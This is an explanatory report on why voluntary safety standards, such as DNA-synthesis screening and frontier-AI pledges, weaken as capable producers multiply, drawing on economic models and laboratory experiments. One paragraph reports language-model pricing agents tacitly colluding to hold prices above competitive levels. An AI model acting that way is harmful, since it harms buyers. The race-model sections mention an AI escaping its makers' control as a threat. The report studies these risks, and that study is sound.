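# How industry self-regulation erodes as the number of capable producers grows

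## What self-regulation is and how it can erode

In industry self-regulation, producers write and apply rules for their own conduct, though no law requires them to. Many of these rules cover advertising or refunds. Some cover safety, and those are harder to sustain because the people at risk are often not the people who buy the product.

In 2009 five companies that made synthetic DNA to order agreed to screen every order and every customer, so that nobody could simply buy the genes of a dangerous pathogen. The five held about 80 per cent of world capacity, according to their founding announcement, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. By contrast, anyone with a forecourt and a few vehicles can enter the British second-hand car trade. Steve Brooker of the consumer body Consumer Focus argued that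 self-regulation had failed there because nobody could corral so many dealers, according to the Communications Consumer Panel's *Ensuring business protects the consumer*. He also blamed weak enforcement, so the number of dealers can't be the whole explanation. Still, like many people, Brooker thought self-regulation could work in an industry with a "smallish" number of players.

If they are right, a safety standard that a handful of firms can maintain together should weaken as the product gets cheaper to make and more people learn to make it. This now matters for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), whose developers have made their own safety pledges.

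### Terms

Definitions of self-regulation differ in how much legal compulsion they allow. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) counts any group of firms that agrees to follow a set of rules, even where the law requires firms to join, as it does in some financial services. A narrower definition suits the question of erosion better, covering only safety rules that producers set and apply themselves, alone or jointly, without a law requiring them to. Including rules that a firm sets alone is contestable, because a legal definition reproduced by FindLaw requires some collective constraint. But such rules are fairly common, and a firm's board can end one with a single decision, whereas the other signatories to a joint rule may object.

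*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) starts from the pessimistic case, in which a firm that pays for restraint and gets nothing back will lose to cheaper rivals. Restraint therefore needs some outside pressure, such as boycotts, lawsuits or the threat of regulation. Shared reputation adds to the pressure. The Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* recounts that after accidents at chemical plants, the share prices of other companies with related operations fell too. Each firm therefore had a reason to care how its competitors ran their plants.

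The same shared reputation encourages firms to free ride, benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any themselves. A firm outside the scheme avoids the cost of compliance and still benefits if a government decides not to legislate because of the scheme. The OECD adds that customers may wrongly assume the firm is a member.

A capable producer is a firm, group or person able to make the product at the level where the risk in question arises. For example, a laboratory with a machine that prints short strands of DNA produces DNA, but it is a capable producer of a virus only if its staff can join the strands into one. Entry cost is the money, skill and equipment needed to become a capable producer. Carter's *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* reported in 2023 that centralised providers still made nearly all synthetic DNA. Benchtop machines lower the entry cost by letting customers print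 DNA themselves instead of ordering it from a provider.

A gatekeeper can hold a standard in place when goodwill doesn't. It is a firm or body that many producers depend on and that can refuse those who break the standard. In *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, v. Engelhardt and Maurer describe large canneries that imposed "dolphin safe" practices on tuna fisheries, and big pharmaceutical companies that demanded antiterrorism precautions from their DNA suppliers. They expect such standards to outlast ordinary pledges because a big buyer can audit its suppliers and will notice cheating sooner than individual consumers would. The arrangement lasts only as long as the producers need the gatekeeper, but while it lasts, the number of producers may hardly matter. A thousand fishing boats, for example, can follow one rule if they all sell to a few canneries.

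A legal backstop is a law, or a credible threat of one, that applies if self-regulation fails. v. Engelhardt and Maurer find that existing or threatened government control generally backed the strongest private schemes before large buyers took on that role.

### Five ways a standard weakens

Self-regulation can erode even when every member keeps its promises, because new companies may enter the market and never join. The Australian Treasury's *Industry environ. and market circumstances where self-reg is likely to be most effective*, a chapter from a government taskforce's report, records a complaint of this kind about telecommunications, which had recently been deregulated. The Australian Consumers' Association told the taskforce that some telecommunications companies took part in self-regulation but a growing number of smaller ones did not.

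Members facing punishment can also resign. Lenox points out that antitrust law forbids firms to boycott a rival collectively, so a scheme's penalties fall only on firms that accept them. In 1985, for example, the US Direct Marketing Association started a list of people who did not want sales calls. The OECD reports that the association could sanction only its own members, and that the government eventually judged the scheme ineffective and wrote a binding rule.

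Other firms remain members but stop complying, or never start. edie's *The role of self-regulation* treats this feigned compliance as one of the two main forms of free riding, alongside refusal to sign. British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012, but a government survey of consumers the next year found that the lenders did not fully comply, according to the OECD. Feigned compliance is easy to miss from outside because membership figures include the firms that don't comply.

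Dilution weakens the text of a standard. Firms with different interests have to agree on the wording, and the OECD warns that they tend to compromise on less demanding provisions. A scheme can win more members by demanding less of them, which widens its coverage but reduces the protection it provides. A standard can also lose force without being rewritten. According to v. Engelhardt and Maurer, retailers came to accept several competing standards in forestry and food safety. When that happens, presumably only the lowest standard binds.

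Finally, law may replace the voluntary rule. This ends self-regulation, but it doesn't necessarily mean the standard failed. According to the OECD, the toy industry wrote a safety standard in 1976, and its successor became a mandatory US rule in 2012. In other cases, the law arrives because the voluntary effort failed. In the early 1990s, several industry codes did too little to stop deceptive charges for pay-per-call telephone services, so Congress legislated in 1992.

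Government rules can also replace self-regulation only in part. In November 2026 the US government made DNA screening, until then a voluntary norm, a requirement for the researchers it funds (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls on Congress to close the remaining gap.

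### Three quantities that people run together

Arguments about erosion often conflate the number of producers, the share of output that follows the standard, and the strictness of the least strict producer, though each can change independently of the others.

Suppose five firms of equal size make all of some product and all follow a safety rule. Fifteen small newcomers then arrive, take 3 per cent of the market between them, and ignore the rule. The number of producers has quadrupled, and the rule now covers 97 per cent of output but only 25 per cent of producers. The least strict producer now has no safeguard. If instead nobody enters and one of the original five drops the rule, the number of producers stays the same, but coverage of output falls to 80 per cent, a much bigger drop than the newcomers caused.

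In DNA synthesis, a share of capacity is easily confused with a share of companies. The consortium claimed about 80 per cent of world capacity at its founding, and it gave about the same figure in a later description of itself, reprinted in SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy*. These are the consortium's own estimates, and they don't show how many firms make up the other fifth or whether any of them screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal for 2030 that more than 80 per cent of companies should screen orders and customers. This goal counts companies, so an industry could reach 80 per cent on one measure and fall far short on the other.

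### Weakest-link and proportional risk

Which quantity matters depends on how the harm comes about. The least careful producer sets weakest-link risk, because a person seeking harm can choose that one. If only one shop in a town sells cigarettes without checking ages, a fifteen-year-old can hear about it and go there, so the diligence of the other shops makes little difference. Proportional risk rises with the share of output made without the standard. Worn brakes are an example, because people don't choose which car hits them. If half as many cars have worn brakes, one would expect roughly half as many of the accidents that worn brakes cause.

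In the example of the fifteen newcomers, 97 per cent coverage removes nearly all of a proportional risk, but it may remove almost none of the risk from a determined person who can find the other 3 per cent. v. Engelhardt and Maurer model the second case, in which a fixed number of adversaries look for dangerous material and the risk of catastrophe does not depend on how much the industry sells. Pollution can be either kind of risk. According to edie, one company's non-compliance may matter for acute local pollution, while global warming depends on the overall total.

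The weakest-link picture assumes that someone seeking to cause harm can tell which producer is careless. Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily find the lax provider. If that works, the risk becomes somewhat more like the proportional kind again, since someone who picks a supplier blindly will usually choose a careful one and may get caught.

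When safety depends on the least careful producer, adding producers does not automatically reduce it. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, finds that adding people makes such a system less reliable when care costs some of them more than others, but not when they are all alike. Entry is dangerous in this model because it brings in someone for whom care is unusually expensive.

### Four industries that are not equally good tests

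Encryption, synthetic DNA, drones and open-source software involve different kinds of restraint, so it would be a mistake to treat them as equally informative precedents for what happens when a technology spreads.

US law restricted the export of strong encryption in the 1990s, and companies obeyed because they had to. The history of these controls can show whether restraint survives as more capable producers emerge outside a government's reach, but it offers little evidence about whether firms keep promises to one another, because these companies had made none.

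DNA screening is the closest match. It began as a joint voluntary standard with a written text and named members, and outsiders could decline to join. It can erode in all five ways, so it deserves the most weight as evidence about voluntary agreements.

Drone geofencing, software that keeps a drone out of restricted airspace, was largely the choice of one Chinese manufacturer, DJI. Other firms had no agreement to free ride on or defect from. The case can test whether a dominant producer keeps maintaining a safeguard when its circumstances change.

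Open-source software, whose code anyone may read, reuse and alter, has norms but no membership. Nobody can resign or be expelled, and there are no signatories by which to measure coverage. It is useful mainly as an example of the far end of the scale, where entry costs almost nothing.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that as entry cost falls and capable producers multiply, a voluntary safety standard will cover less of the industry, its members will comply less, or its text will weaken. One reason to expect this, according to the OECD, is that an industry with few players can more easily agree on rules, enforce them and spot cheats. But the OECD took its list of success factors from consumer agencies' work, most of its case studies lack independent evaluation, and they leave out the schemes that largely failed.

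In contrast, the consultants Tasman Asia Pacific, in *Analysis of market circumstances where industry self-regulation is likely to be most...*, concluded for the Australian taskforce that self-regulation tends to work better with relatively many competing firms that sell similar products. Such firms can share the cost of running a scheme, and misconduct by one is more likely to hurt the sales of the rest. With very few firms, the consultants feared, a scheme would become a way to restrict competition. This seems less damaging for safety than for prices, since firms that barely compete might still keep a strict safety rule. After hearing evidence on both sides, the taskforce concluded that competition helps self-regulation, while a broad spread of small businesses that don't communicate with each other hurts it. It also thought self-regulation most effective where there was no high risk of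 serious or widespread harm, so applying its findings to dangerous technologies requires some caution.

Even when a standard weakens as producers multiply, something else may be responsible. The most obvious candidate is falling margins, because a firm that earns less has less to spend on safeguards. But new entrants may themselves have lowered margins, so falling margins are a separate explanation only when they have another cause, such as a price war between two established firms. Compliance may also become more expensive for reasons unrelated to the number of firms, such as hazards becoming harder to detect, which would tempt even a lone producer to cut back.

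A standard can erode for political reasons even when the market hasn't changed. Firms that adopted a rule to please one government may drop it under the next, and the threat of legal action stops working once nobody believes it. Replacement by law can look like erosion in the records, since a voluntary scheme may lose members simply because a statute now serves the same purpose.

Timing helps distinguish these explanations. If entry causes the erosion, new producers should arrive before the standard weakens, and the erosion should be worst where outsiders take business from members. It counts against the hypothesis if a standard weakens while the same few firms still dominate, or if it holds when many new producers enter and no gatekeeper or legal backstop supports it.

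## Formal models: how the number of producers changes incentives and risk

The usual economic argument that large groups cooperate badly comes from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson studied groups whose members all benefit from something whether or not they helped pay for it, such as farmers who lobby for a higher crop price. As the group grows, each member gets a smaller fraction of the benefit, so it becomes less likely that any of them gains enough to justify the expense. Members of a very large group also don't notice when somebody stops paying, as they would in a small one. Olson expected very large groups to achieve little unless they could coerce their members or reward them individually.

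George Stigler's article *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) examines how firms detect cheating. When firms have agreed to keep prices high, each can gain by secretly offering discounts, and its rivals have to infer the discounts from the customers they lose. A firm with one rival knows where its customers went, but a firm with twenty rivals may lose only a few to the cheat and attribute the loss to chance. Safety breaches are probably even harder to detect, since a firm that secretly skips a test may not win any customers by doing so.

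### How patient firms need to be

Later economists made these arguments precise with repeated games, in which the same firms interact every period and can punish cheating in later periods. The results depend heavily on the discount factor, δ, which is the value a firm places today on a dollar of next period's profit. If periods are years and δ is 0.9, a dollar of next year's profit is worth 90 cents now. Firms have a low δ if they are impatient or expect to leave the market soon.

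Suppose n firms sell identical products and agree to charge the monopoly price. Each earns 1/n of the monopoly profit in every period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole monopoly profit once, after which all the firms cut prices to cost and earn nothing. Let δ be the value today of one dollar of profit next period. Measured in units of one period's monopoly profit, cheating is worth 1 and keeping the agreement is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ). The agreement therefore holds only if δ is at least 1 − 1/n.

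If the firms choose quantities instead of prices, a firm that cheats can't take the whole market. The punishment is also milder, because every firm still earns some profit under ordinary competition. With constant costs and linear demand, δ must be at least (n+1)²/((n+1)² + 4n) for the agreement to hold.

| Number of firms | Lowest δ, price competition | Lowest δ, quantity competition |
|---|---|---|
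| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Firms must be more patient to sustain cooperation as their number grows, whether they compete on price or quantity, but ten firms that compete on quantity need only about as much patience as four that compete on price. How fast cooperation gets harder depends on how much a firm can gain by cheating, which can't be inferred from the number of firms alone.

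The same calculation can account for Stigler's concern about detection. At a δ of 0.9 per year, up to ten firms can sustain the price agreement if they notice cheating within a year. If it takes them two years, a cheating firm collects the monopoly profit for both years, and the limit falls to five firms.

### A threshold for a safety standard

A firm usually gains less by cheating on a safety standard than by cheating on price, since it saves the cost of compliance but doesn't capture the market. A limit on the number of firms can still arise, as an example with invented numbers shows.

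Suppose an industry gains B per period from its good safety record, perhaps because customers trust it and the government leaves it alone. The n firms share this gain equally, and each pays c per period to comply with a safety standard. If one firm violates the standard, it saves c immediately, but the industry loses its reputation by the next period and the standard ends.

A firm that complies gets B/n − c in every period, while one that breaks the rule gets B/n once and then nothing. Compliance pays if (B/n − c)/(1 − δ) is at least B/n, which simplifies to n ≤ δB/c. With B = 100, c = 8 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 11.25, so the standard can last with eleven firms but not with twelve. All twelve would still be better off if everyone complied, since each would receive 8.33 and pay 8. But complying today costs a firm 8 and secures next period's 8.33, which is worth only 7.50 to it now, so it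 prefers to break the rule.

The limit is lower if firms can hide their breaches. Suppose a breach comes to light with probability q in each period, and the standard survives until then. Firms comply only while n is at most Bδq/(c(1 − δ + δq)). With the same numbers as before, the limit is eight firms if q is 0.25 and five if q is 0.1. If Stigler was right that detection gets harder as firms multiply, q falls as n rises, and the standard fails at a lower n than it would if q were fixed.

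Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar effect of secrecy. They model two firms developing a technology that becomes dangerous when it outruns safety research. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. The model also suggests that having few producers does not guarantee restraint. When the risk of disaster is low, both firms race at full speed because neither has enough to lose. When the risk is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its plan), and the firms can hold back without any law. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

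The result in the illustration depends on c being a fixed cost. Suppose instead that compliance costs the same amount per unit sold, and that the whole industry would spend K on it. Each firm then pays K/n and receives B/n, so n cancels out and firms comply if δB is at least K. Real standards impose both kinds of cost. Testing an AI model before release costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million, but having staff check each customer costs more as the number of customers grows. All else equal, the entry of new firms should weaken compliance more when a rule's costs are mostly fixed.

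Fixed costs also mean that firms' sizes matter more than their number. A firm with a market share s receives sB, so it complies only if s is at least c/(δB), or about 9 per cent in the example. Five large firms can each meet this threshold however many tiny competitors they have, but the tiny firms will not comply. Olson similarly argued that a group with one very large member may still get what it wants because that member gains enough to pay for it alone.

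Garvie (1997), in *Self-Regulation of Pollution*, gives another reason to expect self-regulation to be weaker in industries with many producers. In Garvie's model, customers dislike pollution, so a firm that cleans up can charge a higher price. A firm too small to affect the price lacks this incentive, and Garvie concludes that voluntary schemes work best in highly concentrated industries. An industry association can solve the free-riding problem by setting one level of pollution control for every member, provided the members comply.

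### Standards that survive with some firms outside

A threshold like the twelfth firm exists only when a single defection is enough to end the standard. Often the standard would survive one, for example if the government only wants total pollution below some level and may not care that a few firms do nothing.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two firms. Each earns 100 − (10 − e)² dollars, where e is the amount it emits, so without regulation each emits 10 units and earns $100. A regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16, and threatens a tax of $4 per unit unless the firms do so voluntarily. Under the tax, each firm would emit 8 units and keep $64. If both cut to 8 voluntarily, each keeps $96. But either firm can then go back to 10, because the other would rather cut to 6 and keep $84 than face the tax and keep $64.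 One firm then makes the whole cut while the other free rides, and the industry still meets its target.

Dawson and Segerson's earlier version of *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2000) extends this to any number of identical firms. Some group of firms can always sustain the agreement, but the group never includes the whole industry. Members leave until those remaining are cutting so much that they are no better off than under the tax. At that point one more departure would end the agreement, so no other firm leaves.

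The participating group doesn't shrink as a share of the industry when the industry grows, provided that the regulator raises the permitted total in proportion. With the profit figures from the two-firm example, the general formula gives a participation rate of one third (4 firms out of 12, or 400 out of 1,200), and each participant cuts from 10 units to 4. Dawson and Segerson point out that this contradicts the conventional view that free riding gets worse in larger groups. In their model, a firm's temptation to free ride depends on its profits with and without the tax, not on the number of other firms. If the regulator keeps the total fixed as the number of firms grows, participation can rise or fall.

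This is evidence against the hypothesis, at least in theory, but it depends on two conditions. There must be a legal backstop that applies to every firm if the agreement fails. The participants must also be able to make up for the free riders, as they can with pollution by cutting more than their share. They can do this only when risk is proportional. If one DNA company sells to anyone who asks, its competitors can't compensate by screening their own customers twice. Such agreements may also be unstable in practice. Dawson and Segerson quote a 1997 survey by the European Environment Agency, which found that small and medium-sized firms often free ride on trade association agreements. The agency thought this might not do much environmental damage in itself, but could jeopardise the whole agreement.

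Coverage does shrink in another model of partial participation. Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, consider certification schemes whose members may put a label on their products, for which some customers pay extra. The first members to join make the scheme cheaper for each other by sharing its fixed costs. Beyond a certain size, extra members make it more expensive per head, for instance because a large membership is harder to monitor, or they make the label less exclusive. Firms keep joining until the gains are used up, which happens when

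f(θ) − αθ − c(n) = 0.

Here θ is the strictness of the standard, f(θ) is the extra amount customers will pay for it, αθ is the extra cost of production, and c(n) is each member's share of the cost of running a club with n members. The total number of firms in the industry is not in this equation, so a club with room for 20 members covers every producer in an industry of 20, 40 per cent of them in an industry of 50, and 20 per cent in an industry of 100. Each firm in the model makes one unit, so the club's share of output falls at the same rate.

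This can happen without any firm cheating or resigning. Some of the outsiders may not be free riders, because an industry association that can turn firms away would stop admitting them at the size where running costs per member are lowest, which is smaller still. The result depends on the cost per member rising as the club grows. If automated audits prevented that, the club could grow along with the industry.

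### When large buyers set the standard

Producers in all these models decide for themselves whether to comply. v. Engelhardt and Maurer, whose examples of canneries and pharmaceutical companies showed buyers acting as gatekeepers, also formally model how a large buyer can make that decision for its suppliers.

The large buyer wants a strict standard because it has more to lose if somebody misuses the product and the government shuts the technology down. A small buyer prefers a lax standard and lower prices. The large buyer therefore insists on what the paper calls a "single homing clause", which requires a supplier to apply the strict standard to every customer. A supplier that relaxes its standard to serve the small buyer loses the large buyer's orders. It also faces a higher expected bill from lawsuits, since its product is more likely to be misused. This bill doesn't depend on how much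 the supplier sells, so it needs more sales to break even, and the small buyer can't provide them. The small buyer may threaten to buy only from lax suppliers, but no such supplier can survive, so the small buyer ends up buying the strict product.

If this is right, self-regulation depends on having few buyers, rather than few producers as Olson's argument would suggest. The large buyer has more influence over its suppliers if attackers can find out which supplier is lax, because that supplier's expected legal costs then rise faster.

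However, v. Engelhardt and Maurer show only that this result is possible. They demonstrate this step with a graph that uses one particular cost function, and they label the paper a work in progress. The result also depends on suppliers fearing lawsuits. A start-up with few assets has little to lose in court, so it might break even on the small buyer's orders alone. If entry is cheap, more of these firms could appear and undermine the arrangement.

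In the same model, an established supplier may push for a weak standard to keep competitors out, because a strict standard lowers every supplier's expected legal costs and so allows smaller firms to survive. This casts doubt on the assumption that newcomers are the lax ones. According to the paper, the newcomers in DNA synthesis favoured the stricter rule.

### The chance that everyone complies

Every producer must comply to remove a weakest-link risk. If each of n producers complies independently with probability p, all of them comply with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, this is 77 per cent for 5 producers, 36 per cent for 20 and 8 per cent for 50.

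The expected share of producers that comply is 95 per cent in all three cases. A proportional risk therefore stays the same, while the weakest-link risk rises sharply. Better compliance reduces the weakest-link risk, but for a 90 per cent chance that all 50 producers comply, each would have to comply with a probability of about 99.8 per cent.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg apply similar reasoning to people with good intentions in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider a group in which any member can act alone, for example by publishing a dangerous discovery, and each judges independently whether doing so would be good. If everyone acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. Suppose releasing a technology would be harmful, and each developer has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking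 it safe. With 20 developers, the chance that at least one releases it is 64 per cent, even if none is greedy or careless. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should take others' restraint into account or agree to follow a majority. This requires the developers to know about one another, which also becomes less likely as their number grows.

### Races to be first

Producers may also cut corners to beat a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ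 is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when μ is small. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety). Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, and a team's carelessness matters only if it wins, so each team has less to lose by taking risks. The formulas for this case and two others give the following probabilities of disaster at an enmity of 0.5.

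| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters most and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

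In much of this table, the danger is greater when developers know about their rivals, but that result is sensitive to the models' assumptions. A later paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, discusses earlier work in which a developer that overestimates its rival takes too many risks, and one that learns it is far behind may give up.

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with a single winner, and only the winner's safety counts. This fits a one-time escape of an AI from its makers' control, but not misuse, since the tenth firm to build a system can sell it to a terrorist just as the first could. For risks like misuse, the model leaves out much of the danger from additional producers. Its teams also can't make agreements and don't face a regulator.

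Two recent models reach broadly the same conclusion about the effect of the number of firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though winning has a negative expected payoff. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

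*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race between AI companies. Slowing down gives safety research time to catch up, but each company counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and it loses ground in competing for customers if it slows down. In the main calculation, the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. Gan took the 75 per cent from another group's scenario and fitted the model to it, so these figures are not forecasts, and the direction of the change is more informative than the exact percentages.

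That calculation also assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, having more companies can make each one race less hard. Total risk still rises with the number of companies in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one company to five.

The number of companies stops mattering in Gan's model if each publishes its discoveries immediately. No company can then get ahead, so none gains by rushing, and any number of companies will slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But real companies publish late and incompletely. Also, the danger in this model is an AI that its makers fail to control, so the result doesn't cover the risk that other people misuse what the companies publish.

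### Are producers' choices independent?

The pⁿ calculation assumes that firms choose independently, but they read the same news, face the same regulators and often rely on the same auditors. Suppose each firm complies with probability 0.99 when political pressure is strong and 0.91 when it is weak, and that each condition holds half the time. The average is still 0.95, but the chance that all 50 firms comply rises from 8 to 31 per cent. In the extreme case, where one gatekeeper's inspection decides the outcome for all firms, the chance is 95 per cent for any number of firms. But when compliance fails, it tends to fail in many firms at once.

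Firms also react to each other. Some AI companies have acknowledged this by making pledges that depend on what their rivals do. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one firm's credible commitment to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds a weaker response. When one of three companies slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the other two cut the share of their computing power devoted to improving AI from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, whereas a common rule holding all three to that pace would lower it to 6 per cent.

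A small step towards restraint by one company can backfire. In Gan's model, rivals respond by slowing down only if the prize for winning is large enough compared with what each company keeps whether it wins or not. Otherwise they speed up. The prize has to be more than 3 times that amount with three companies, 8 times with four and 15 times with five, so one company's restraint is less likely to spread as the number of companies grows.

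Finally, p probably varies between firms and changes as the industry grows. If compliance has fixed costs, firms with smaller market shares have less reason to comply, so p falls as n rises and pⁿ falls faster than it would if p were constant. Newcomers may also differ from existing firms. Adding one firm with only an even chance of complying halves the chance of full compliance, which is about the same effect as adding 13 or 14 firms that each comply with probability 0.95.

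## Laboratory experiments on group size and cooperation

The models above assume that firms calculate correctly and care only about profit. Real people often cooperate more, or less, than these models predict. Since the 1950s, economists have studied this by paying volunteers, usually students, to play competing firms. Most of these experiments concern prices, and like the firms in the models, the players are tempted to undercut each other. Economists call it tacit collusion when players avoid undercutting each other without having discussed it.

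A safety standard requires something similar. A company that delays a product to test it gives up sales that a less careful rival can take, so it will probably test only if it expects its rivals to test too.

Collusion is a far from perfect analogy for a safety standard. It harms buyers, so they switch to a firm that breaks the agreement. A safety standard may protect buyers, so some may prefer a firm that complies. Governments also prosecute price-fixing but often encourage safety agreements. A safety standard might therefore survive among more firms than a cartel could. However, violations may be harder to detect, since a company may hide a skipped test for years, while players in these experiments can usually see what their rivals did in the last round.

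*Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Gomez Martinez, Onderstal and Schinkel, 2025) describes an experiment closer to a safety standard. Two firms each choose whether to sell a product that harms a third party, and in some markets they may agree on which product to sell while still competing on price. But every market has two firms, so the experiment can't test whether such agreements get harder as the number of firms grows. Evidence on the effect of that number comes mainly from experiments on price and output.

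### Two firms and four firms

The best-known result comes from *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, a 2004 paper by Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler, who reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four or five firms per market. Each player repeatedly chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Some two-firm markets colluded by restricting output. Three-firm markets tended to produce about as much as theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate, and no market with four or five firms colluded.

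Earlier research had left unclear whether three firms collude more than four. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined the published experiments in a meta-analysis and ran two more with 368 participants. Collusion fell from two firms to three and again from three to four, whether firms set prices or quantities and whether or not they were identical.

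Small groups seem to benefit from facing the same rivals repeatedly. Orzen (2007), in *Counterintuitive number effects in experimental oligopolies*, compared players who kept the same rivals with players who got new ones at random. Keeping the same rivals raised prices substantially in two-firm markets but hardly changed them in four-firm markets.

Four firms might learn to collude if they had more time. Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran markets of two and three firms for 1,200 periods, while most experiments last a few dozen. Competition was fierce for the first 25 to 50 periods, then slowly gave way to collusion. Players learned to match each other's output, so a firm that expanded soon lost its advantage, and when a firm cut back, the others soon did too.

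Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the experiment with 12 people in six two-firm markets and 24 people in six four-firm markets. Each period lasted four seconds. Three of the two-firm markets reached the output that maximised their joint profit and stayed there. None of the four-firm markets did so permanently, though one came close around period 800. In the last 400 periods, the average price with four firms was about 12. Full collusion would have produced a price of 50.5, and even firms that ignored each other's interests should have reached about 21. But six markets is a small sample. If one four-firm market in five could learn to collude, all six would still fail about a quarter of the time.

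AI systems that set prices behave somewhat similarly. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on the language model DeepSeek-R1 compete with each other. Prices were 22 per cent above the competitive level with two agents, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. When one of two agents was instructed to care only about immediate profit, the price was 10 per cent above the competitive level, so making one agent impatient undermined collusion about as much as adding two patient agents.

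### Talking and punishing

Players in these experiments have to guess each other's intentions, but companies that want a safety standard can meet and discuss it. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, tested how much difference discussion makes, using 168 students in markets of two, four, six or eight firms. In each period every firm named a price from 0 to 100, and the firm with the lowest price served all the customers. In the main experiment, students played the first phase without communicating, then in the second phase could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting each price.

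| Firms | Average price, silent | Average price, with chat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices rose in all 24 markets once the students could talk, and eight firms that talked did slightly better than two that didn't. More firms still meant lower prices, but the benefit of talking rose from about 43 points with two firms to 75 with four, and was 54 with eight. Two firms can often keep prices high without talking, so they have less to gain from it. With only six markets of each size, it is uncertain exactly how the benefit varies with the number of firms.

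These results fit poorly with a fixed limit on the number of firms. After the twentieth period, each phase had a five-in-six chance of continuing for another period. If players treat this as their discount factor, the formula for price competition allows collusion among up to six firms. Yet four firms fell well short of collusion when they could not communicate. Eight firms that could communicate did collude, although their prices drifted down over time and might have ended up lower in a longer experiment.

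Large groups also found it harder to recover from a breakdown. When firms could chat, the chance that a price below 99 returned to 100 in the next period was 19 per cent with two firms, 9 per cent with four, 4 per cent with six and 1 per cent with eight. If safety standards follow the same pattern, a single lapse would be harder to reverse in an industry with many producers.

More encouragingly, cooperation continued after communication ended. In six other four-firm markets, students could chat in the first phase but not in the second. Their average price fell only from 89 to 67, compared with 6 in four-firm markets where students had never talked. Practice alone can't explain this, because students who stayed silent in both phases had an average price below 6 in the second. A standard that firms agree on early may therefore survive for some time without regular meetings, at least among those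 firms.

Studies of real cartels give less clear results, since many prosecuted cartels had numerous members. Fonseca and Normann suggest that this is a selection effect. Two firms that can keep prices high without communicating have little reason to risk an illegal meeting, so they rarely end up in court. Formal safety codes may be a similarly skewed sample of self-regulation, because two or three firms that restrain themselves informally leave no code to study.

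Cooperation also depends on what firms tell each other. In *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thöni, 2020), some firms exchanged verifiable information about their past conduct, and others exchanged non-binding statements about their future conduct. The verifiable information raised prices only slightly, while the non-binding statements raised them more. This is a little surprising, since firms didn't have to do what they said they would. The result suggests that publishing compliance records may do little for a safety standard unless firms also discuss what they intend to do.

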